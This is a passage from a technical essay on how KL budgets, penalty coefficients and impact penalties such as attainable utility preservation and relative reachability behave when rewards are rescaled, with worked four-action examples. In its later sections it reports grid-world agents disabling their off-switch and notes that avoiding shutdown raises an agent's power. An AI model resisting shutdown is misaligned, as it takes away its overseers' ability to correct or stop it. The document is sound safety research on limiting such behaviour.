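Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β is the positive number that brings the divergence to exactly ε. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, prove that this solution is unique. A short proof starts by solving the formula for r(a) and averaging over the actions of any policy π:

Σ π(a)·r(a) = β·KL(π‖p) − β·KL(π‖π\*) + β·ln Z.

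Within the budget, the first term on the right is at most β·ε. The second term is never positive, and it is zero only if π equals π\*. Since π\* uses the whole budget, it maximizes both terms, and every other policy within the budget has a lower expected reward. The same equation gives another result of Yang and colleagues, that a policy within the budget whose expected reward is g below the best is at most g/β nats from π\*. Any training method that stays within the budget and nearly reaches the best expected reward must therefore produce a policy close to π\*.

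In the example, when β = 1, the multipliers for the four actions are 1, 2.72, 7.39 and 20.09. Multiplying the base probabilities by these gives 0.4, 0.815, 1.478 and 2.009. Dividing by their total, 4.702, gives probabilities of 0.085, 0.173, 0.314 and 0.427, which have a divergence of 0.536 nats from the base probabilities. An agent with a budget of 0.536 nats therefore picks "reckless" 43 per cent of the time.

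The β in the formula is the KL coefficient at which a penalised agent would choose the same policy. With a budget, ε and the rewards determine β, so the designer doesn't choose it. If the rewards are 20 times larger, β is also 20 times larger, and r(a)/β stays the same.

The agent will also use its whole budget for a trivial gain. If all four rewards shrank to a thousandth of their size, it would still pick "reckless" 43 per cent of the time. Neither a fixed ε nor a fixed q keeps the agent near the base policy when little is at stake.

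Raising the budget above ln 10, or 2.30 nats, has no effect, because that is already enough to pick "reckless" every time. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026), which uses a KL budget to shift weight towards the simulated worlds where a robot does worst, states that every finite budget has a matching β. With a finite list of options, that is true only for budgets below the ceiling.

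### What happens when the spacing changes

Squaring the rewards and keeping the budget at 0.536 nats gives the last column of this table.

| Action | Base policy | Rewards 0, 1, 2, 3 | Rewards 0, 1, 4, 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| wait | 0.4 | 0.085 | 0.145 |
| careful | 0.3 | 0.173 | 0.145 |
| fast | 0.2 | 0.314 | 0.229 |
| reckless | 0.1 | 0.427 | 0.482 |

When the rewards are squared, the agent picks "reckless" more often and, to stay within its budget, moves probability from the middle actions back to "wait". No other value of the budget ε restores the old behaviour. With the original rewards, the logarithm of π(a)/p(a) rises by equal steps from one action to the next, but with squared rewards the steps are in the proportion 1 : 3 : 5, whatever the budget.

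Changing the reward of "reckless" alone shows how strongly the agent responds to spacing:

| Reward for "reckless" | Its probability at q = 0.3 | Its probability at ε = 0.536 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.01 | 0.333 | 0.261 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.427 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.333 | 0.511 |

The agent with a budget takes "reckless" less often than the quantilizer does when "reckless" is barely better than "fast". It takes "reckless" more often when a faulty proxy greatly overrates that action, but the budget keeps the probability close to one half.

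In the bottom row the other three rewards are practically equal, so the agent faces a reward with only two values. This is an exception to the rule about spacing. If rewards are always either u or v, with u below v, a strictly increasing function f does the same to them as the affine function with c = (f(v) − f(u))/(v − u) and d = f(u) − c·u. The budget then survives every increasing function of the reward. Many tasks have rewards like this, such as a mathematics answer that is right or wrong. If the base policy succeeds with probability s, the agent succeeds with the probability x above s that solves

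x·ln( x/s ) + (1 − x)·ln( (1 − x)/(1 − s) ) = ε,

provided the budget is too small for certain success. With s = 0.1 and ε = 0.536, x is 0.511, as in the table. The exception even covers outcomes that depend on chance, as long as the designer applies the function to the outcomes themselves. It ends as soon as somebody introduces partial credit, because three values have a spacing.

The spacing of rewards also determines whether an agent with a KL budget can exactly match best-of-n sampling, which uses only their ranks. If u is a response's quantile under the base policy, best-of-n gives it density n·uⁿ⁻¹, while the budgeted agent gives it density proportional to exp(r(u)/β). The two agree only if r(u) equals β·(n − 1)·ln u plus a constant. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves an equivalent condition on the distribution of rewards.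 Among reward functions that rank responses the same way, therefore, only one allows an exact match, up to a positive affine transformation.

The spacing matters less when the agent is close to pure maximisation. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that the divergence between policies resulting from different transformations of the same reward shrinks in proportion to β as β approaches zero. In the four-action example, the agent chooses "reckless" every time under both sets of rewards once the budget reaches 2.30 nats.

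### Nats, bits and labels

At a divergence of one nat, the agent's actions are 2.72 times as probable under its own policy as under the base policy, on a geometric average. At 0.536 nats the factor is 1.71. Dividing by ln 2 converts nats to bits, so a limit of 0.536 nats allows exactly the same policies as a limit of 0.773 bits. Errors arise only if someone leaves out the unit. A reader who takes 0.536 to be in bits will impose a limit of 0.371 nats, and the agent will pick "reckless" 36 per cent of the time instead of 43.

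KL divergence depends on the probabilities of actions, not their names, so relabelling or reordering the actions has no effect, and neither does converting a robot's motor commands from newton-metres to foot-pounds. Splitting "fast" into "fast on the left" and "fast on the right" also has no effect if both earn the same reward, because the agent multiplies their base probabilities by the same factor. The split does affect a bonus for randomness, because the agent can collect more of it by spreading its choices over the two new actions.

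Merging actions, however, can lower the measured divergence. If an observer records only whether the agent was slow ("wait" or "careful") or quick ("fast" or "reckless"), the divergence falls from 0.536 to 0.413 nats. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that merging can never raise the divergence, and leaves it unchanged only if, within each merged group, the agent has scaled every action's probability by the same factor. This matters for language models, which choose each token (a word or piece of a word) from a very large vocabulary. An estimate that saves computation by lumping the unlikely tokens together can stay under the limit while the true divergence exceeds it.

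### From coefficients to limits

Early methods for improving a policy in small steps often limited the length of the change in its parameters, which depends on how the policy is parameterized. In *Relative Entropy Policy Search*, Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010) recount that Kakade replaced this length with one based on Fisher information in 2002, and that Bagnell and Schneider showed a year later that Kakade's measure approximates KL divergence. Their method, REPS, directly limits the KL divergence from the distribution of data the agent has already seen. *Sample-Efficient Diffusion-based Reinforcement Learning with Critic Guidance* (2026) still builds on REPS's exponential update.

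REPS also showed early on that a budget without reward units may not suit every task. Peters and colleagues say that the best ε depends on the problem and the number of samples, and that too large a value can destroy the policy. In their simulated table tennis task, where a successful hit earned 1 and a failure 0, the results depended heavily on the starting policy. Learning that began at a success rate of about 24 per cent could stall at about 39 per cent, while a better starting policy led to as much as 59 per cent.

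Trust region policy optimisation, or TRPO, made KL limits popular in deep reinforcement learning. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, first proved that an agent never gets worse if each update maximises estimated reward minus C times the divergence, where

C = 4Aγ/(1 − γ)².

Here γ is the discount on later rewards, and A is the largest amount by which any action is better or worse than the policy's average in the same state. A is in units of reward, so the coefficient C is too. With γ = 0.99, C is 39,600 times A, which allows only very small steps. Schulman and colleagues found it hard to choose a smaller coefficient robustly, so they used a hard limit on the KL divergence instead.

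In "Trust Region Policy Optimization", a limit of 0.01 nats per update worked for all the simulated robots: a swimmer, a hopper and a walker. A rival method with a fixed coefficient managed the easier tasks but never learned to hop or walk forwards, even with the best of a range of step sizes. Unfamiliar units can't explain that failure, because tuning would have corrected for them. More likely, the right coefficient changes during training.

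*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) gives both reasons for preferring a limit: one coefficient rarely suits different problems, or even a single problem from start to finish. In the paper's own tests, however, fixed coefficients did about as well as adjusted ones. Averaged over seven robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, fixed coefficients of 1, 3 and 10 scored 0.71, 0.72 and 0.69, while versions that adjusted the coefficient to reach a target divergence scored between 0.68 and 0.74. The paper's preferred method, PPO, removes the incentive to move the ratio of new to old probabilities outside the range 0.8 to 1.2, and it scored 0.82. Those bounds have no reward units either, but the full PPO objective can include a bonus for randomness, and that bonus's coefficient does have reward units.

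Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation*, switched to a limit explicitly because reward and KL divergence are on an arbitrary relative scale. Their algorithm, MPO, finds β by minimising

g(β) = β·ε + β·ln Σ p(a)·exp( r(a)/β ).

Multiplying the rewards by c and replacing β with c·β leaves the exponents unchanged and multiplies g by c. The minimum therefore moves from β to c·β, and the policy stays the same. *SPO* (2024), a later method with the same kind of limit, reports that a single ε worked in every environment it covered, whereas a coefficient might have needed retuning for each.

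Settings from these papers are not all directly comparable. TRPO and PPO average the log-ratio over the old policy's actions, while MPO averages it over the new policy's. The example agent's averages are 0.548 and 0.536 nats, but if an agent never waits, the first is infinite and the second can still be small. All three methods also measure each update from the previous policy. In the four-action example, eight updates of 0.01 nats each move the agent more than 0.536 nats from its starting policy, because divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance travelled. Limiting the total change requires measuring it from a fixed base policy, as *ARES* (2025) does in training a model to adapt the length of its reasoning.

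Some developers now train without a KL restraint. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points to large-scale training of reasoning models that succeeded with no KL penalty, and objects that a KL limit does not correct a faulty proxy, since the agent still maximises the wrong reward over a smaller set of policies. This is a good reason to improve the reward as well, but a weaker reason to drop the limit, which bounds the damage from errors that nobody has found yet.

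### One budget for many situations

A language model's designer can limit the divergence on each prompt or only the average across prompts. With an average limit, all prompts share one β, so multiplying each prompt's rewards by a different constant can change the policy. Adding a different constant to each prompt's rewards still leaves the policy unchanged, as *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) shows for policies of this exponential form.

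Suppose an agent faces the four-action problem in two equally common situations, with an average KL budget of 0.536 nats. If a designer doubles the rewards in one situation, the KL divergence rises to 0.83 nats there and falls to 0.24 nats in the other. If each situation has its own limit, and therefore its own β, the doubling doesn't change the agent's behavior.

*TROLL* (Becker, Freymuth and colleagues, 2025) applies a separate limit to every token. If an update would move the probabilities for the next token too far from the previous model's, the method replaces them with the closest probabilities inside the limit, which are a weighted geometric mean of the old and the new. Compared with PPO's clipping, this raised success rates by roughly 3 to 10 percentage points in mathematics and 7 to 18 in programming. The gains held across several ways of turning rewards into a training signal. These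 results show that exact limits train well, but they don't show whether one limit ε suits every reward scale, because the experiments did not rescale the rewards.

### Separate budgets for several objectives

A designer with two objectives usually adds them up with weights, and those weights have units. If a vacuuming robot earns reward for square feet cleaned and loses it for kilowatt-hours used, the weight on energy is in square feet per kilowatt-hour. *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues, 2020) sets priorities with KL budgets instead. For each objective, the method finds the best policy whose KL divergence from the current policy is within that objective's budget. It then fits a single policy to all of these. An objective with a larger budget has more influence, and one with a budget of zero has none.

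They tested this on a choice between three actions, "left", "right" and "up", with two objectives. The KL budgets were 0.01 and 0.01 for equal priority, 0.01 and 0.002 to favour the first objective, and 0.002 and 0.01 to favour the second. For comparison, they trained an agent on a weighted sum of the rewards, with weights of 0.5 and 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.1 and 0.9. Both methods learned to prefer "up" for equal priority, "right" when the first objective was favoured, and "left" when the second was. They then multiplied the first objective's rewards by 20. The weighted-sum agent now preferred "right" in all three cases. The agent with separate budgets kept its original preferences, because the β for the first objective had also grown by a factor of 20.

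The weighted agent also had a KL budget of 0.01 nats. The budget gave no protection, because multiplying one part of a sum by 20 is not an affine transformation of the sum. A budget makes the units of the total reward irrelevant, but the designer had already relied on those units when adding up the parts.

A larger test used a simulated humanoid that had to run fast while using little energy. The researchers trained many policies with each method and measured the area of trade-offs the policies covered, where a larger area is better. They then made the energy penalty ten times larger and stretched the measuring area to match, so policies that behaved as before would have covered exactly ten times the area. The area rose from 5.9 million to 69 million with separate budgets, slightly more than tenfold, but only from 5.0 million to 26 million with weights, about half of what unchanged behaviour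 would have given.

On a task of copying recorded human movement, the weighted method covered a somewhat larger area than separate budgets did, although the researchers judged the movements from separate budgets to look closer to the recordings. Separate budgets also share a drawback with any fixed budget: the energy objective gets its full influence even when energy use hardly differs between actions, so the agent gives up task reward to save almost no energy.

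### Hard limits on side effects

A designer can also limit a side effect directly, by having the agent maximise expected reward while keeping its expected side effect at or below a limit L. The constraint doesn't involve reward, so the two-line proof applies and L needs no conversion when the rewards change by a positive affine transformation. L is measured in the units of the side effect, so if a designer switches to a unit half as large, a limit of 2 has to become 4. Choosing L also takes knowledge of the task. Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues point out that it is hard to know in advance how much effort a robot's motors will need.

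The spacing of rewards can matter even more here than with a KL budget. In the four-action example, with L = 2 and no base policy, the best choice is "careful" half the time and "fast" half the time, for an expected reward of 1.5. After the designer squares the rewards, the best choice is "wait" two-thirds of the time and "reckless" one-third of the time. The expected side effect is still 2, but the agent now chooses only the two extreme actions, which it avoided before. If the limit applied to each action separately, the agent would pick "careful" with either set of rewards, because that is the most rewarding action with a side effect of at most 2.

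## Penalty coefficients are prices in units of reward

A penalty coefficient is the price, in reward, of each unit of something the designer wants to discourage. The KL coefficient β is the reward deducted per nat of divergence from the base policy, and the impact coefficient λ is the reward deducted per unit of side effect. If a designer multiplies every reward by ten but leaves the coefficient unchanged, the same achievement offsets ten times as much of what the designer wanted to discourage. To keep the old behaviour, the designer has to multiply the coefficient by ten as well.

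### The conversion rule

Let w be a penalty coefficient and D(π) the penalty that a policy π incurs, so that the agent maximises

Σ π(a)·r(a) − w·D(π).

For the KL coefficient, w is β and D(π) is KL(π‖p). For the impact coefficient, w is λ and D(π) is the expected side effect. Now replace each reward r(a) with c·r(a) + d, where c is positive, and replace w with c·w. The agent's objective becomes

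Σ π(a)·( c·r(a) + d ) − c·w·D(π) = c·( Σ π(a)·r(a) − w·D(π) ) + d.

Every policy now scores c times its old score plus d, so the best policy stays the same. Converting the penalty coefficient requires only its old value and c. Penalty coefficients can therefore be converted under positive affine transformations, whereas q and ε need no change.

The penalty has a scale of its own. If a designer switches to a unit that makes every penalty m times as large, the coefficient has to be m times smaller. Both changes together give

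w′ = w · c/m,

which is the way a density converts from one pair of units to another. If rewards are in points and side effects are in litres of spilled paint, then λ = 0.4 means 0.4 points per litre, or 0.0004 points per millilitre. A β of 1 point per nat is 0.69 points per bit.

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) notes that λ generally has to do this unit conversion in addition to its main job, setting how much side effects matter. The paper also describes λ as a Lagrange multiplier, the price at which a penalised agent would choose what an agent with a hard limit chooses. In the four-action example, that price is 0.5 units of reward per unit of side effect. With the expected side effect limited to 2, the best expected reward is 1.5, from an even mix of "careful" and "fast". Raising the limit to 3 allows "fast"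 every time, for a reward of 2, so the extra unit of side effect adds 0.5. At λ = 0.5, a penalised agent is indifferent between "careful" and "fast", the same two actions that the limited agent mixes.

### Tenfold rewards in the four-action example

The table shows what the KL coefficient does when the rewards change size.

| Rewards | β | Divergence in nats | Probability of "reckless" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
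| 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 1 | 0.005 | 12% |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 0.54 | 43% |
| 0, 10, 20, 30 | 1 | 2.30 | over 99.9% |
| 0, 10, 20, 30 | 10 | 0.54 | 43% |

With β fixed at 1, the agent goes from nearly copying the base policy to almost purely maximising reward. The divergence in the third row is almost at its maximum of ln 10 nats.

The impact coefficient changes the agent's choice in jumps. At λ = 0.4 the four actions are worth 0, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.6 after the penalty, so the agent picks "fast". With tenfold rewards and the same λ they are worth 0, 9.6, 18.8 and 27.6, and it picks "reckless". Raising λ to 4 makes them worth 0, 6, 8 and 6, which restores "fast". Each action has a range of λ in which the agent picks it:

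| Choice | λ with rewards 0, 1, 2, 3 | λ with rewards 0, 10, 20, 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| reckless | below 0.33 | below 3.33 |
| fast | 0.33 to 0.5 | 3.33 to 5 |
| careful | 0.5 to 1 | 5 to 10 |
| wait | above 1 | above 10 |

Because of these ranges, λ = 3.5 would also restore "fast" with the larger rewards in this task, but multiplying λ by c is the only rule that works for every set of rewards.

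### β matters only relative to the spread of rewards

The agent with a KL coefficient gives each action probability p(a)·exp( r(a)/β )/Z, so β affects it only through the ratio r/β. There is an exact formula for the resulting divergence if the rewards of the base policy's actions follow a normal distribution, with mean m and standard deviation σ. Under the agent's policy, the density of a reward r is proportional to

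exp( −(r − m)²/(2σ²) ) · exp( r/β ).

Completing the square gives another normal distribution with the same spread σ and a mean of m + σ²/β. The average of exp( r/β ) under the original distribution is Z, and for a normal distribution

ln Z = m/β + σ²/(2β²).

The log-ratio for an action is r/β − ln Z. Averaging it over the agent's own actions gives

KL = ( m + σ²/β )/β − m/β − σ²/(2β²) = σ²/(2β²).

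The mean cancels because adding a constant to the rewards changes nothing, which leaves only β/σ. If σ is 0.1, a β of 0.1 allows 0.5 nats, and the agent's average reward is one standard deviation above the base policy's. If σ is 1, the same β allows 50 nats, and the average reward is ten standard deviations above the base policy's. Under a normal distribution, fewer than one in 10²² of the base policy's actions would score that high. No real reward is known to be normal that far from its mean, so 50 nats is a sign that the penalty has stopped restraining the agent, not a reliable estimate of how far the agent will move from the base policy.

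The rewards in the four-action example aren't normal, but they also have a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy, so they are a fair test of the formula. At β = 1 the formula gives 0.5 nats, and the true figure is 0.54. With β still at 1, both figures are about 0.005 nats if the rewards are a tenth as large. If the rewards are ten times as large, the formula gives 50 nats, and the true figure is 2.30. The formula is a good approximation for any distribution of rewards as long as β is much larger than σ.

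The square in the formula matters for language models because some prompts produce more varied rewards than others. A prompt whose rewards have twice the spread gets four times the divergence at the same β. Some designers divide rewards by their spread before training, so that β equals the ratio of penalty coefficient to reward spread, which determines the divergence.

The coefficient on a bonus for randomness is also in units of reward, and many algorithms now tune it automatically. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives an example with final rewards of 1, −1 and −20. With a coefficient of 1, the agent prefers an action that always ends at −1 to one that can lead to 1. Multiplying all three rewards by 1.2 would reverse that preference.

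### Two recent statements of the problem

In *IncentRL*, Wu, Kang and Yin (2026) put a coefficient on a different KL divergence, the one between the outcomes an action leads to and the outcomes the designer prefers. They point out that multiplying the reward and the coefficient by the same constant leaves the best policies unchanged, so a coefficient of 1 doesn't universally mean an even balance between reward and divergence.

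In one of their examples, the designer wants the first of two outcomes three-quarters of the time and the second a quarter of the time. The first action produces exactly this mix and earns 0. The second action always produces the second outcome and earns 1, with a divergence from the desired mix of ln 4, or 1.39 nats. The agent takes the second action if the coefficient is below 1/ln 4 = 0.72, so at a coefficient of 1 it follows the designer's preferences. Doubling the rewards raises this threshold to 1.44, so an agent with a coefficient of 1 then ignores the designer's preferences.

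Wu and colleagues also prove a condition under which the penalty is too weak to change the best policy. It applies when

β·C/(1 − γ) < Δ,

where C is the largest possible penalty in one step, γ is the discount, and Δ is the smallest amount by which the best action in any state beats the next best. Δ is in units of reward, so a coefficient that passes this test can fail it after somebody shrinks the rewards.

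In their experiments on a small grid task, where the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, a coefficient of 0.01 gave a mean success rate of 98 per cent over three training runs, against 90.5 per cent with no penalty. The coefficient alone can be misleading because, in the method's public code, it multiplies a penalty of between about 2.76 and 6.91 nats at each step. An episode of 100 steps therefore loses at least 2.76 units of reward before discounting.

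In the second case the coefficient is a pure number and still doesn't carry over. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, train a small language model, the teacher, by reinforcement learning, and then use what changed in it to improve a stronger model, the student. The student's reward for a response is the logarithm of the teacher's probability for it after training divided by the probability before. If the teacher ended up at the best policy for a reward r and a KL coefficient β, this log-ratio equals r/β minus a constant for each prompt. The student maximises the log-ratio minus α times its own divergence from its starting point. Its best policy therefore multiplies each starting probability by a factor proportional to

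exp( r/(αβ) ).

The log-ratio and the divergence are both in nats, so α has no unit. But in units of the original reward, the penalty per nat of divergence is αβ, and whoever trained the teacher chose β. Suppose teacher and student both start from the base policy of the four-action example, and α is 1. The student then picks "reckless" 43 per cent of the time if the teacher's β was 1, and 75 per cent of the time if it was 0.5.

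Feng and colleagues observe that nobody can recover the teacher's reward scale or its coefficient from the two versions of the model, and conclude that there is no way to convert in advance between the teacher's reward units and the student's coefficient. In their tests, the best fixed α differed between pairs of models. The method still raised one student's score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 48.3 to 58.3 per cent.

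A designer can partly avoid this obstacle by sampling the student's responses and measuring the spread of the log-ratios, because the formula above shows that α divided by that spread determines the divergence. This would make settings comparable across pairs at the start of training, but no one setting would be equally good for all of them. Feng and colleagues argue that the log-ratio becomes unreliable once the student drifts towards text to which both versions of the teacher assign low probability, and some students may reach such text sooner than others.

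### Increasing functions and sudden jumps

Squaring the rewards changes the effect of both coefficients. With rewards of 0, 1, 4 and 9 and β still at 1, the agent picks "reckless" 98.5 per cent of the time. Raising β to 3.9 returns that to the original 43 per cent, but the agent then waits 17 per cent of the time, twice as often as before. No β restores all four original probabilities, and no KL budget did either.

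The impact coefficient λ has no conversion for the squared rewards, because no setting makes the agent prefer "fast" or "careful". "Reckless" is the best action at every λ below 1.5, and "wait" is the best at every λ above it.

With the original rewards, the extra reward per extra unit of side effect falls with each step up the list, from 1 to 1/2 to 1/3, so an agent with a fixed penalty coefficient stops somewhere along the way. Squaring the rewards changes these ratios to 1, 3/2 and 5/3. Because the ratio now rises with each step, the agent either goes all the way up the list or stays where it is.

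*Low impact agency* (2023), a review of methods for limiting side effects, suggests restricting the agent to the efficient frontier, the actions for which no alternative offers more value with less impact. All four actions are on this frontier and stay on it when the rewards are squared, because squaring keeps the rewards in the same order. Applying any increasing function to the rewards leaves the frontier unchanged, but some actions on it may not be chosen at any penalty coefficient.

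Armstrong and Levinstein foresaw such a jump for their own coefficient, μ in U = u − μR. A designer could start with μ so large that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI becomes useful. They warn that a million small reductions might have no effect and the next one might take the AI straight past the safe range. In the four-action example with squared rewards, the agent jumps from waiting to recklessness however small the steps are, because there is no safe range between the two.

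Even when a safe range exists, its width is in units of reward. With the original rewards, the agent picks "fast" or "careful" when λ is between 0.33 and 1, and a designer who lowers λ by 0.1 at a time will find that range. If the rewards were a tenth as large, the range would run from 0.033 to 0.1. The same step would then take λ from 0.1, where waiting ties with "careful", to 0, where there is no penalty. Lindner and colleagues point out more generally that tuning in fixed steps may always skip the safe settings. Lowering λ by a fixed percentage at least removes the dependence on units.

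Armstrong and Levinstein's deeper worry was that for some AIs, no value of μ is both safe and useful. Just the news that an AI had done something might affect economic policy and the development of later AIs, so any visible action could count as a large impact.

### What a bounded task reward adds

Armstrong and Levinstein's requirement that the task reward have an upper bound gives μ a meaning that survives rescaling. Suppose the task reward u lies between 0 and M, and that doing nothing earns 0 with no impact. The agent will only choose an option if u − μR is at least 0. Therefore

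R ≤ u/μ ≤ M/μ.

The agent never accepts an expected impact above M/μ. Multiplying the task rewards by c multiplies both M and the converted μ by c, so the ratio stays the same. The ratio is in units of impact alone, like a hard limit.

In the four-action example, M is 3. At λ = 0.6 the limit is 5, which rules out "reckless", whose side effect is 6. At λ = 0.4 the limit is 7.5, which rules out nothing. The agent still picks "fast", but a designer who knew only the maximum reward couldn't have been sure it would. A designer who gets the bound by squashing an unbounded reward into a fixed range is applying an increasing function to the reward, so they have to choose μ afterwards.

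The limit M/μ is only as informative as the unit of R, and Armstrong and Levinstein propose several versions of R. One describes the world by a very large number of variables and takes the largest change that the AI makes in the probability of any combination of their values. This change can't exceed 1, so if μ is smaller than M, the limit is above 1 and excludes nothing, however drastic the AI's effects. Another version takes the largest difference that the AI makes to the expected value of any utility function in a large set. This difference depends on the scale of the functions. Doubling them all doubles R and halves the μ that the designer needs.

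Changing the penalty coefficient λ can't fix a penalty that measures the wrong thing. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant under a penalty on the mass of its waste. The penalty treats a kilogram of oxygen the same as a kilogram of poison, so the AI may choose a process that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless waste. If λ is high, the AI shuts down the plant, and at any lower value it may still choose the toxic process.

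### Attainable utility preservation

In *Conservative Agency* (2019), Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli tried to remove the scale of the utility functions from the penalty. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions alongside the main one. The agent estimates how well it could pursue each auxiliary function and incurs a penalty for changing that ability, but it doesn't pursue these functions. Breaking a vase, for instance, hinders every goal that involves the vase, so an agent that preserves its ability to achieve many goals has a reason to leave the vase alone.

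Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most discounted reward that the agent could go on to collect under auxiliary function i if it took action a in state s. Let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The penalty is

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |,

added up over the auxiliary functions. Increases count as well as decreases, because an agent that avoids being switched off becomes better able to achieve almost anything. The method then divides by a scaling term, which by default is the agent's total ability to achieve the auxiliary goals if it does nothing:

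SCALE(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

The agent maximises r(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a)/SCALE(s). If an action changes the agent's prospects by 5 per cent of what they would otherwise have been, the penalty subtracts 0.05λ from the reward.

They tested AUP in five small grid worlds, each with a tempting side effect, such as irreversibly pushing a crate into a corner or disabling an off-switch. The auxiliary functions were 30 sets of random numbers between 0 and 1, with no information about crates or switches. AUP got the best outcome in all five worlds, and a sweep with a simpler version suggested that five random functions would have been enough. Turner (2022) later extended the method to larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*.

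Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli prove two facts about changes of scale. The first concerns the auxiliary rewards. Replacing each of them with c times itself plus b turns Qᵢ into

c·Qᵢ + b/(1 − γ),

because the agent collects the extra b at every step for ever. The constant cancels when one Q is subtracted from another, so PENALTY is simply multiplied by c. If SCALE is also a penalty, such as the PENALTY of some mild reference action, it is multiplied by c too. The ratio stays the same, and λ needs no change.

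Unlike the penalty, the default SCALE is a sum of values rather than of differences, so a constant added to the auxiliary rewards doesn't cancel out. With a single auxiliary function, if doing nothing is worth 200 and an action lowers this to 190, the ratio of the penalty to SCALE is 10/200, or 0.05. At the discount used in the experiments, γ = 0.996, adding 1 to every auxiliary reward raises both values by 1/(1 − γ) = 250, to 450 and 440, and the ratio falls to 0.022. For this action, the effect is the same as cutting λ from 0.67 to 0.30.

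In another state, where doing nothing was worth 100, the change would have the same effect as cutting λ to 0.19. No single new λ would offset the change in both states, so λ can't be converted. Subtracting 0.8 from every auxiliary reward would make SCALE zero in the first state, and the agent would have to divide by zero. Turner and colleagues restrict the default to auxiliary rewards that are never negative. In Stevens's terms, the default SCALE needs auxiliary rewards on a ratio scale, which has a true zero, while using a reference action requires only an interval scale.

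The second fact is that if the main reward r becomes c·r + b, multiplying λ by c keeps the best policy the same, which is the conversion rule again. The proof assumes that episodes never end. In the grid worlds, where reaching the goal usually ends the episode, adding a positive b at every step could remove the agent's reason to finish, as it did in Mountain Car.

### Why AUP agents stop at λ = 1

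In these experiments, whatever the grid and whatever the random auxiliary functions, the agent never finished by reaching the goal if λ was above 1. Such a clean threshold could suggest that λ has a natural scale at last. It comes from the way episodes end. After the end the agent can't collect any auxiliary reward, so every Qᵢ drops to zero and the penalty for the final move is

Σ | 0 − Qᵢ(s, ∅) | = SCALE(s).

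The ratio is exactly 1. The goal is worth 1, so the agent's net reward for reaching it is 1 − λ. When λ exceeds 1, this is negative, and the agent stays put because doing nothing incurs no penalty.

If the goal were worth g, the net reward would be g − λ and the threshold would be g, so the threshold of 1 is the goal's reward. Dividing by SCALE makes the penalty unitless, but λ is still an amount of the main reward. The AUP penalty therefore still needs a unit conversion, although Lindner and colleagues remark that it already measures utility, as though this made the conversion unnecessary. It measures utility for the auxiliary goals, whose scale is unrelated to that of the main reward.

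The division helps a designer choose a starting value for the coefficient. Armstrong and Levinstein had little idea where to start lowering μ. With AUP, in a task that ends at a goal, a designer can start λ just above the goal's reward, where the agent will not finish the task, and lower it from there. In the crate world, lower settings brought the side effects back. In the off-switch world, two weaker variants of AUP left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, and at those values they had no reason to reach the goal.

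Turner and colleagues suggest, loosely, that λ expresses how far the designer believes the reward might be wrong. Doubling all the rewards shouldn't change that belief, but λ has to double to keep the agent's behaviour the same. The ratio λ/g fits their interpretation better. Their default of λ = 0.67 then means that the penalty for finishing is 67 per cent of the reward for finishing.

### Relative reachability and a comparison that fails

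The same experiments included an older method, relative reachability, with a coefficient of 0.2. Although the goal was worth 1 for both agents, this coefficient isn't directly comparable to AUP's 0.67 because the two methods measure their penalties in different units. AUP's coefficient being more than three times as large therefore doesn't show that the designers set AUP to be more cautious.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability*, penalise an agent for making states of the world harder to reach than they would have been without it. Each state has a reachability between 0 and 1, and the penalty counts only reductions. An action that increases what the agent can do by a tenth may therefore carry no penalty, whereas AUP penalises it by 0.067.

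A change of units also reverses the comparison. If we divide every reachability penalty by five and multiply its coefficient by five, the agent behaves exactly as before, but its coefficient is now 1.0, which is larger than AUP's. By Suppes and Zinnes's rule, the claim about which setting was more cautious is therefore meaningless. Krakovna and colleagues made a much larger change of this kind when they first defined the penalty as the sum of the losses over all states and later as the average. In a world with 1,000 states, a coefficient of 0.2 on the sum is equivalent to 200 on the average.

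Their experiments used a reward of 50 for the goal. Leaving aside a small negative reward for moving in one of the worlds, a coefficient of 0.2 with a goal reward of 1 is equivalent to a coefficient of 10 with a goal reward of 50, provided both agents compute the penalty the same way. For each penalty in each world, they tried eight coefficients from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that worked best. This is a fair way to compare types of penalty, because the search compensates for differences in their units. But they chose the best coefficient using the designer's true objective, which the agent couldn't see, and a designer who could compute that objective in a real task would have little need for a penalty.

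We can compare the agents' behavior. In the tests by Turner and colleagues, relative reachability failed in two of the five worlds where AUP succeeded. In one of those two, the agent disabled its off-switch. Staying switched on doesn't make any state harder to reach, so the penalty for disabling the switch would be zero at any coefficient.

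## Pessimism coefficients differ according to how uncertainty is measured

An agent with a fixed penalty coefficient becomes less cautious when its rewards grow. An agent with a fixed pessimism coefficient may become less cautious, become more cautious, or behave as before, depending on how the designer measures the agent's uncertainty about the reward.

### Three rules and their units

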